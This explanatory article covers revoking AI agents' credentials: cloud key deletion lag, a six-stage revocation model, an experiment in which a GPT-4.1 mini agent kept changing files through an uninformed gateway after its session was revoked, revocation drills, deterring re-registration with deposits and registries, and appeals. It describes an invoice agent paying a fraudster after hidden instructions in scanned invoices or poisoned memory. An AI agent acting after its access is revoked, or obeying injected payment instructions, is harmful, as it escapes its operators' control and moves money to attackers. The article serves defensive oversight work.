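Sessions need a separate test because they can outlast the key that started them. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes sign-in sessions in Amazon's cloud that kept their permissions after the account's owner deactivated the original key. CrowdStrike advises companies to give the compromised account a rule that denies it all access.

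Some security writers doubt that such lists suit software. Cloud Security Alliance's *We are fixing the wrong problem in non human identity security* criticises companies for governing non-human identities with models designed for human users. The objection is partly valid for agents, which can create a token for one task and finish with it before anyone could record it. The company should therefore also list the accounts and programs that can create tokens. If it revokes only the tokens it finds, one of those programs can issue another a minute later.

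Dashboards can show access as revoked when it still works, or as active when it has ended. In Microsoft's login system, deleting an agent's identity leaves behind any user accounts created for the agent. Microsoft says these accounts don't appear as disabled or deleted, although the agent can no longer log in with them. Administrators can't delete agents' identities in the ordinary admin website and must use a programming interface or PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool.

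Help Net Security suggests recording when the company disabled each retired agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the disabling, somebody or something is still using the agent's access. This check can't detect a working key that nobody has used since the identity was disabled. A thief could keep such a key for months before using it, so the company also has to test whether the key still works.

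### How long deleted keys keep working

Leon, of the security company Aikido, did this with keys for Google's cloud services in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, he created a key, deleted it, and kept sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. According to Google's console, a key could no longer be used once deleted, but the shortest trial lasted nearly eight minutes, the longest nearly 23, and the median was about 16.

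| Credential | Time it kept working after deletion |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Amazon cloud access key | About 4 seconds |

Leon takes the Amazon figure from another researcher, Eduard Agavriloae, who found that four seconds was long enough to use the deleted key to create new credentials. After a revocation, a company should therefore check its list of credentials again for any created while the old key still worked.

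The Google keys did not stop working all at once, because the deletion reached some of Google's servers before others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The success rate also varied by region. When Leon sent requests from three regions in parallel, about 49% succeeded over the whole period from the eastern United States and from western Europe, but only 22% from Southeast Asia. If the invoice agent had such a key and about half of its requests succeeded, it could make around 80 successful calls in a typical 16 minutes after deletion.

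The delay could exceed 23 minutes. If conditions stay the same, an eleventh trial has a 1 in 11 chance of lasting longer than any of the first ten. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes and monitoring the key's use in the meantime. He reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix". As he understands it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security fault. Google can revoke a service account key in about five seconds, so customers whose software can use either type of key can reduce the delay by switching to service account keys.

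### Six stages of a revocation

Leon could observe only whether Google accepted his requests. A company that runs its own login server and gateways can also see where a revocation gets stuck. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by two independent researchers and one at Nanchang Hangkong University, divides the process into six stages:

1. **Recorded.** The issuer records the revocation.
2. **Queued.** The issuer's server puts a signed message in a queue for sending.
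3. **Acknowledged.** A receiver, which is a server that takes messages on behalf of several gateways, confirms that the message has arrived.
4. **Stored.** The receiver checks the signature and saves the message.
5. **Enforced.** Every gateway saves an instruction to refuse the credential and returns a receipt.
6. **Prevented.** Over a stated period, no forbidden action takes effect through any of the gateways.

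Many systems report success at the third stage, but the researchers argue that evidence from the first four stages can never establish that a revocation is complete. Suppose that in each of two companies, a receiver has stored the revocation message. In the first company, all the gateways then refuse the agent. In the second, one gateway never gets the message and lets a payment through. The records from the first four stages look the same in both companies, so a rule that uses only those records must call both revocations complete or both incomplete, and it will be wrong about one of them.

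The researchers acknowledge that this argument does not apply if every gateway is certain to stop accepting a revoked credential within a known time, because the company can then wait that long. A gateway that refuses all agents once its revocation list is 10 minutes old gives this guarantee, provided that it actually applies the limit.

Receipts from the gateways are better evidence, but they show only that a gateway has saved the revocation instruction, which it may still fail to apply to some calls. The researchers' monitoring software therefore also requires a record of whether each test call produced a file, payment or other effect. If the software detects a forbidden effect, it reports a violation, which a later receipt does not cancel. If a record is missing, it reports the outcome as uncertain.

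To compare these standards of evidence, the researchers used eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Accepting a stored message as proof of completion wrongly passed all seven incomplete cases, and accepting a full set of gateway receipts wrongly passed five of them. The six-stage rule passed none of the seven. The researchers wrote both the cases and the rule, so this mainly confirms that the software follows the rule. They also limit a "complete" result to the gateways on a list, the calls tested and the period observed, so it would not reveal a gateway that somebody had left off the list.

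### An acknowledged message that never reached the gateways

The researchers then recreated the situation described in their argument on 16 rented Amazon servers. Eight were gateways, and two receivers served four gateways each. The login server ran Keycloak, a widely used open-source program, which sent revocations as pushed messages. The researchers divided 225 test calls among the gateways in advance. Each call would create a file or add a row to a database.

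The researchers tested each revocation under three conditions. Under normal delivery, both receivers passed the message on. In the fault condition, a firewall rule blocked the second receiver from contacting its four gateways but left every other connection working. In the recovery condition, the researchers then removed the rule and retried the calls. They measured the result by counting new files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

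With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls. In the fault condition, the second receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, but its four gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. After recovery, the gateways again refused every call, so the missing messages are the only plausible explanation for the 112 effects. The researchers repeated the sequence 30 times, then another 30 times on a new set of servers, and got the same counts every time.

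The paper reports this result as 49.78%, which is 112 divided by 225. That percentage comes from the design, because half of the gateways belonged to the receiver that the researchers cut off, and those gateways had 112 of the calls. In a smaller test, the researchers gave all 225 calls to a gateway that had not received the message, and it accepted all of them. The experiment shows that an acknowledged revocation can fail completely at some gateways, but not how often this happens in real companies. The sixty identical repetitions don't help estimate that frequency, because the researchers caused the fault each time.

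Keycloak can also hold messages for receivers to collect instead of sending them out, and this worked in a separate test. But it would not have recovered the revocation lost in the experiment, because Keycloak had already marked that message as delivered and no longer kept it for collection. A company therefore needs a system that detects when a gateway has not confirmed receipt and sends the revocation again. Without one, a gateway can miss a revocation even when both delivery methods work.

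### What an agent does after the revocation

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, but an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last, so the researchers also used the agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks that test how well models use tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked on ten tasks involving files and databases. As soon as the agent's first tool call finished, the researchers ended its login session and waited until both receivers had verified the revocation. They ran each task twice with normal enforcement and twice without the gateway being notified of the revocation.

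| | Normal enforcement | Gateway uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with calls after the revocation | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls the gateway accepted | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files and databases | 0 | 145 |

Many of the accepted calls changed nothing, and two of the 18 runs produced no changes. An agent can do harm through a gateway that hasn't received the revocation, but it doesn't always do so.

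The agent made 11 times as many calls when the gateway let them through. With normal enforcement, it made fewer than two later calls per run that had any, compared with about 19 without it. A count of refused calls in a log, such as 31, therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how many calls the agent would have made with access.

The agent completed only four tasks to the benchmark's standard across 60 runs, including 20 in which the researchers revoked nothing. A newer model would probably do better and might respond differently to a refusal, so the contrast between the two columns matters more than the exact numbers.

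### Two hypotheses that failed

The researchers also published two unfavourable results. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, they added a second route by which gateways could learn of a revocation that someone had blocked on the first. They had decided beforehand that a practical method should use no more than 8.1 messages per gateway. They compared the second route with having the gateways regularly read a shared log of revocations.

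| Gateways blocked | Method | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Pushed messages with a second route | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Reading a shared log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Pushed messages with a second route | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Reading a shared log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

With half the gateways blocked, the second route failed the test because its 9.5 messages exceeded the limit. The researchers were right to report the failure, but they chose the limit themselves. A company whose agents make payments would willingly send three or four more messages per gateway to prevent about 49 unauthorised calls.

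The researchers also expected that dividing protective effort according to a risk score would cut harm by at least 30% compared with protecting everything equally. When they tested this on records of 204 MCPMark runs, the risk-based version did slightly worse, though the difference could easily have been chance. This result doesn't support checking only a company's riskiest gateways.

### A revocation drill

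A company can borrow the experiment's design without its 16 servers. The drill uses a test agent, so the real ones keep working:

1. Create two test credentials of the same kind as the agent's, with their full lifetime remaining. One is for revoking, and the other stays valid throughout.
2. Choose a harmless call with an effect that somebody can count, and confirm that every gateway accepts it with both credentials.
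3. Revoke the first credential and note the time.
4. Try both credentials at every gateway every five seconds. Record acceptances, refusals and missing answers separately.
5. Go on until the revoked credential has had no acceptance anywhere for at least five minutes.
6. Compare the gateways' answers with the effects that actually appeared.

A revocation drill needs two credentials with their full lifetime left, only one of which is revoked. Gateways refuse expired credentials as well as revoked ones, so if a one-hour token has 15 minutes left when the drill starts, a gateway that never receives the revocation will still refuse the token after 15 minutes. The unrevoked credential is used to check that the gateway still accepts valid ones, because a gateway that refuses both may have broken down.

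The test call also has to be harmless but subject to the same revocation rules as the action it stands in for. If the company allows older revocation information for reading an invoice than for making a payment, a drill that only reads invoices is not a useful test of payments. Paying one cent from one of the company's accounts to another would be better.

The five minutes in step 5 allow for gateways that run on several servers, as Google's service does. Trying every five seconds gives 60 tries, which is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one acceptance from a gateway that still accepts 5% of calls. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would often record much too short a lag.

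Suppose a company with eight gateways runs the drill and gets these results:

| Gateway | Last acceptance | Refusals from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 5 to 7 | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 14 minutes 55 seconds | 15 minutes |

The revocation lag is 15 minutes, the time gateway 8 took to stop accepting the credential, because an agent refused at the other gateways can send all its calls through that one. At 10 calls a minute, it could make 150 calls in that time. The average of about two minutes therefore doesn't show how well the company is protected, and neither does the fact that seven of the eight gateways stopped within 20 seconds.

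The company should then find out why gateway 8 took so long. If the gateway downloads a revocation list every 15 minutes, the pushed message probably never arrived and the list ended the agent's access instead. In that case, the backup worked, but the company was relying on it without knowing. Gateway 8's missing receipt should have raised an alarm within about a minute, so the company should fix that alarm as well as the connection.

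Next, the company repeats the drill but blocks all revocation messages and lists from reaching one gateway. It leaves the gateway's other connections alone and revokes a new test credential. The gateway cannot receive this revocation, so once its revocation information is older than the freshness limit, it should refuse the payment with either credential, because it can no longer determine which is valid. If the limit is 10 minutes and the gateway still accepts either credential after 11 minutes, it is failing open, even if it is configured to fail closed.

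Finally, the company restores the link and waits. The gateway should accept the valid credential again and keep refusing the revoked one, without anyone resending the revocation. If it accepts both, it has lost the message for good, just as polling would not have recovered the message that Keycloak had marked as delivered.

The drill can't test a gateway that isn't on the company's list. The company can find unlisted gateways by comparing its list with the tools' own records, such as the bank's log of the addresses that have sent it payments. An address that doesn't match any known gateway may belong to a forgotten test server, or to an agent using a key that bypasses the gateways. The company should run the drill on a new gateway before using it for real work, and again after any change to how the gateway receives revocations.

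## Preventing return under a new identity and correcting wrongful revocations

Even if every gateway refuses a revoked key, the agent may return under a new name. Suppose an outside supplier runs the invoice agent and sells its services to several companies. If the supplier can register the agent again, the agent can return within minutes with the same model, tools and false bank details. An issuer can prevent this by revoking something broader than the key, but doing so is more likely to stop agents that have done nothing wrong.

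### What a revocation can attach to

Suppose a model version has a fault that makes it follow payment instructions hidden in scanned invoices. Across 50 companies, 500 agents run on this version, and 120 of them can make payments. One company has 15 agents, ten on the faulty version. Only four of the 15 can make payments, and these are identical invoice agents on the faulty version. One of the four pays a fraudster, and the issuer has to decide what to revoke.

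| What the issuer revokes | Agents affected | Faulty agents that can still pay | Harmless agents stopped | How an operator could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 119 | 0 | Get a new key for the same agent |
| One running instance | 1 | 119 | 0 | Start a new copy with the same memory |
| One configuration | 4 | 116 | 0 | Change a word of the prompt |
| The model version | 500 | 0 | 380 | Give a false model name |
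| Everything the company runs | 15 | 116 | 11 | Register a new company |
| The model version's permission to pay | 120 | 0 | 0 | Give a false model name |

The last option is best here because the issuer knows which version is faulty and which action is dangerous. If someone steals a key, the issuer should revoke only that key. If someone poisons one agent's memory, the issuer should stop only that instance, since the other three have their own memories. Revoking everything an operator runs makes sense if the operator is dishonest.

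A configuration hash is better for approving agents than for banning them. If the gateway accepts everything except banned hashes, a banned agent can get back in after a small change to its prompt.

To recognise a returning agent, a service also needs an identifier that other services use. Chan and colleagues point out that an ordinary access token can't link an agent's activity across services, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. They suggest an agent ID that could do both. But an ID prevents a return only if the operator can't easily get another one.

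### The cost of cheap new names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how people can return under new identities on internet forums and auction sites. In its model, participants meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

Everyone can cooperate when nobody can change names, because other participants will punish a cheat in the next round. If participants can take new names whenever they like, a cheat can collect two points and return as a newcomer. A large group that trusted newcomers only until somebody cheated would end up distrusting them nearly all the time, because somebody makes an honest mistake in almost every round.

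The alternative is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established participants cheat newcomers in a share q of their meetings, and newcomers put up with it because they will be better off later. Let α be the share of participants who leave each round and make way for newcomers. In a large group with very few mistakes, the smallest q that works follows from three steps:

1. Cheating an established participant gains one extra point.
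2. Returning as a newcomer costs q(2 − α) points on average. The returning cheat loses 2q(1 − α) to established participants, and gives up the qα it would have gained by cheating newcomers itself.
3. The cheat pays this cost only if it stays for another round, which has a probability of 1 − α.

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

q ≥ 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If a tenth of participants leave each round, established participants have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Each time, the pair earns one point in total instead of two. The average loss per newcomer is 1/(2 − α) points, where α is the fraction of participants who leave each round. Here that is 0.53 points, or about 5% of the ten points each newcomer could have earned in an average stay of ten rounds. With an average stay of only four rounds, the loss rises to 14%.

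Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than distrusting newcomers until they prove themselves. Honest newcomers face this distrust too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. An agent that a company creates for a single job would therefore spend much of its short life earning trust. If the company itself had a lasting identity, it could earn trust once and use it for all its agents.

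In practice, dues could be lower fees or smaller jobs. Lower fees are better in the model, because the customer gains what the newcomer loses, while turning down a useful job benefits nobody. For AI agents, though, small jobs also limit the damage a faulty newcomer can do, a benefit the model omits.

An entry fee could replace dues, but it affects rich and poor participants differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, the rich value money a hundredth as much as the poor do, and participants stay for ten rounds on average. A fee large enough to deter the rich would be worth about 111 points to a poor participant, who can expect to earn only ten points and would stay away. Likewise, a fee that is trivial to a large software company could exclude a student's honest agent.

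### When a good reputation makes cheating worthwhile

A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. The preprint *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines which effect is stronger, using a mathematical model and simulations but no data from real agents.

In the model, an agent has an average rating and a measure of how much evidence supports it. Together these determine v, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent. In each period the agent can either earn a fee f on that amount or steal a share θ of it and start again with almost no reputation, which costs a fixed amount k. The agent values a dollar next period at β dollars now, where β is between 0 and 1.

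The calculation is simplest when reputations change very slowly. An honest agent then expects about the same fee every period, with a total present value of fv/(1 − β). Without a deposit, stealing pays if

θv − k + income after starting again > fv/(1 − β)

In Gatta and colleagues' main example, the agent can steal 70% of its business or earn a 6% fee. If β is 0.9, its future fees are worth 60% of that business, which is less than it can steal. The cost of starting again, set at 5% of the largest possible volume, deters small agents from stealing. Their formula implies that stealing becomes worthwhile once the agent handles about 45% of that largest volume. A customer who picks the agent with the best reputation could therefore be picking the one with the most reason to steal.

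If β is 0.95, the fees are worth 120% of v, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. An operator who expects to close next month will value future income much less, so an issuer can't assume reputation affects every operator the same way.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can remove its reason to steal. With β at 0.9, and a deposit that costs the agent 3% of the deposit's value each period to maintain, the formula implies that a deposit of about 8% of v is enough at every volume. In the model, a larger deposit also makes an honest agent put less effort into its work, because each extra customer earns it less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend a deposit no larger than necessary.

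They also compare letting an agent that cheats keep its name and long record, with one bad rating added, against making it start again from almost nothing. In their simulations, starting again generally deterred cheating better, because an agent with a long record could absorb one bad rating. An issuer could cancel the trust that the agent had built up and still keep the operator's identity on file, so that the operator couldn't escape its past.

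In the model, an agent weighs profits and cheating always damages its reputation. An invoice agent with false bank details in its memory isn't weighing profits, so the threat of losing a deposit won't stop it. The deposit could still compensate the victim and might encourage the operator to test the agent more often.

### A deposit for the invoice agent

An issuer can calculate a deposit with a simpler comparison. Suppose an established invoice agent earns its supplier $40 a day. A new one earns $10 a day and takes 60 days to become established. Registering again costs $50, and the supplier could steal $5,000 before anyone stops the agent.

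| | Amount |
|---|---|
| One-off gain | $5,000 |
| Lost income while rebuilding trust, 60 × ($40 − $10) | −$1,800 |
| Re-entry fee | −$50 |
| Net gain from cheating | $3,150 |

The supplier gains from cheating unless it also loses a deposit of at least $3,150. With exactly that deposit, a supplier that cheated every 60 days would average $40 a day, the same as an honest one. In general, cheating doesn't pay if

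p × (deposit + re-entry fee + lost income) > one-off gain

where p is the probability that the issuer catches the supplier. If it catches only half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than $8,150.

A patient supplier could get round this by running a second agent honestly under another name. If the first loses its reputation, the supplier can switch to the established second agent and lose almost no income. The deposit then has to cover $4,950 even if the issuer catches every cheat. The issuer could instead limit how much the agent can pay out before anyone checks its work. If the supplier could steal only $1,800, the lost income and the fee would already outweigh the gain, as long as it had no spare agent.

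### Old attestations in public registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries in which agents from different organisations could find and assess one another. The registries run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, and have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Ethereum's revised text of *ERC-8004*, which predates the launch, describes three registries.

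Anyone can register an agent in the identity registry and get the next number, so an operator with a bad record can register again. The number is also a token that its owner can transfer or sell. Ratings are filed under the number, so a buyer could put a worse agent behind a good record. According to skills.sh's *managing agent identity*, a guide for developers, a transfer clears the agent's payment address. That stops payments from going to the old owner but doesn't remove the old ratings.

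The reputation registry stores scores from clients. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of three blockchains in which more than 98% of the ratings had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top score was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100, a level that a cautious customer might require. An operator who re-registers could therefore get a new reputation from a friend or from another of their own agents.

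The validation registry is meant for independent checks, such as rerunning an agent's work, and is the closest of the three registries to a behavioural attestation. In the pre-launch version, each record has a score and the time of its last update, but no expiry date. A validator that later finds a fault could reduce a pass to zero. But the registry's summary gives only the number of checks and their average score, so a pass from a year ago counts as much as one from yesterday. A verifier should look up each check's date and ignore any check that is older than its own limit or was made before the agent last changed owner.

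These checks are still largely hypothetical. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that the validation registry had no meaningful content yet, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no live version of the registry on the blockchains it covered.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum proposal, would link an agent's registrations on different blockchains to one account. A penalty would stay with the account even if the operator removed the registration that earned it, while good ratings would count only as long as the link remained. This would stop an operator from escaping a penalty by dropping one registration, but perhaps not by abandoning the whole account and opening another. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004 gives an agent an identity on the ledger without linking it to a person or company that would suffer the consequences.

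### Lasting identities and privacy

The obvious way to stop operators from returning under a new identity is to tie every agent to a verified person or company. This reduces privacy only a little when the agent handles a company's invoices, but much more when it helps someone find treatment for an illness or report an employer's crimes. An ID that many services recognise could also show attackers which agents are worth targeting. Chan and colleagues warn that stored identities can leak and that less anonymity may discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and reveal it only when necessary, for example in legal action.

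Friedman and Resnick propose an arrangement in which even the intermediary doesn't know which identifier belongs to whom. Each person gets only one identifier for a given setting, such as a group of related forums:

1. The applicant creates a new pair of keys and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The applicant sends the disguised key to the intermediary and signs the request with their real identity.
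3. The intermediary checks that this person has never had an identifier for this setting, then signs the disguised key.
4. The applicant removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, and others can check it without learning who the applicant is.

The intermediary could still guess who holds a new identifier by noting who applied just before it appeared, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. The method also needs a reliable way to confirm that each applicant is a different person. This is difficult when the applicants are companies, because one owner can register several.

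A person's agent could use one such identifier for shopping and another for medical questions. If a shop banned the shopping identifier, the operator couldn't return to the shops under a new identifier of this kind, but the medical services wouldn't learn of the ban. However, a mistaken ban could be permanent, since nobody can replace the identifier.

### When the revocation is the mistake

An issuer that can revoke credentials at once has power over everyone who depends on them. It might revoke credentials wrongly because an employee mistypes a model version or a competitor sends false evidence. A thief who breaks into the issuer's account could also revoke them, and the issuer itself could threaten revocation to settle a dispute over fees. If each of the 500 agents costs its owner $2,000 a day when idle, as the invoice agent does, mistakenly revoking the model version costs $1 million a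 day.

The issuer should first check who is requesting a revocation. It can require a signed request from someone it has authorised, and treat complaints from anyone else as a reason to investigate. It can make an exception for a report of a stolen key if the sender signs the report with that key. The signature shows that the sender can use the key, so either the owner wants it revoked or somebody else has it.

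Large revocations should need two people's approval, but waiting for the second can be expensive. If the fault is real and each of the 120 payment agents loses $7,200 a day, a half-hour delay costs $18,000. The issuer can avoid the delay by letting one person suspend any number of agents for two hours. The suspension then ends unless a second person has confirmed it, so a false alarm would cost at most about $83,000. Someone has to be on duty to give the second approval, or the faulty agents could start making payments again after two hours.

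For each revocation, the issuer should record the reason, the evidence, the time and who approved it. The affected operator needs to see enough of this record to contest the revocation, while other verifiers may need only a general reason, such as "stolen key" or "failed test". ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to a rating. A revocation log could similarly let operators attach a response, so that verifiers could read both sides during an appeal.

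Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and answer it by a set deadline. The issuer has to preserve the agent's logs and memory, because deleting them could destroy the operator's only evidence. Chan and colleagues leave open what recourse people should have when a certificate contains mistakes. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, there is no central authority to hear an appeal, so the operator would have to persuade each verifier separately.

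Friedman and Resnick's model suggests that if participants forgave everyone who claimed to have made an honest mistake, cheats would make the same claim. An appeal should therefore depend on evidence, such as a log showing that another program made the payment.

Verifiers can reduce an issuer's power by accepting credentials from several issuers, so that one issuer's mistake doesn't stop an agent everywhere. But an agent whose credential was rightly revoked by one issuer can then apply to another. Each issuer should therefore ask applicants about earlier revocations, check with the issuers involved, and judge the evidence itself. If issuers copied one another's revocations, a single mistake would again stop the agent everywhere.

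### Bringing an agent back

If an appeal shows that the issuer made a mistake, the agent should return quickly. If its configuration hash still matches and its attestation is in date, the issuer can give it a new token at once. If the attestation has expired, the agent needs to take the test that would have been due anyway. The issuer should also correct the log and notify every verifier that received the revocation, or the agent may keep losing work because of a withdrawn accusation.

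If the revocation was justified, the operator has to fix the cause before the agent returns. For the invoice agent, this means removing the false bank details, finding out how they got into its memory, and blocking that route. The tester should then examine the agent with its working memory and try to plant false details there. If the agent passes, it should get new credentials, so that no verifier has to start accepting a credential it was told to refuse.

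After that, the company can limit the agent to small payments to known suppliers and check every one. At 288 payments a day, ruling out the earlier error rate of one payment in 20 takes about five hours, and ruling out one in 1,000 takes more than ten days, calculated as for the auditor's checks. The company can raise the limit in stages as these checks continue, and should leave payments to new or changed accounts until last, because the agent went wrong on those.
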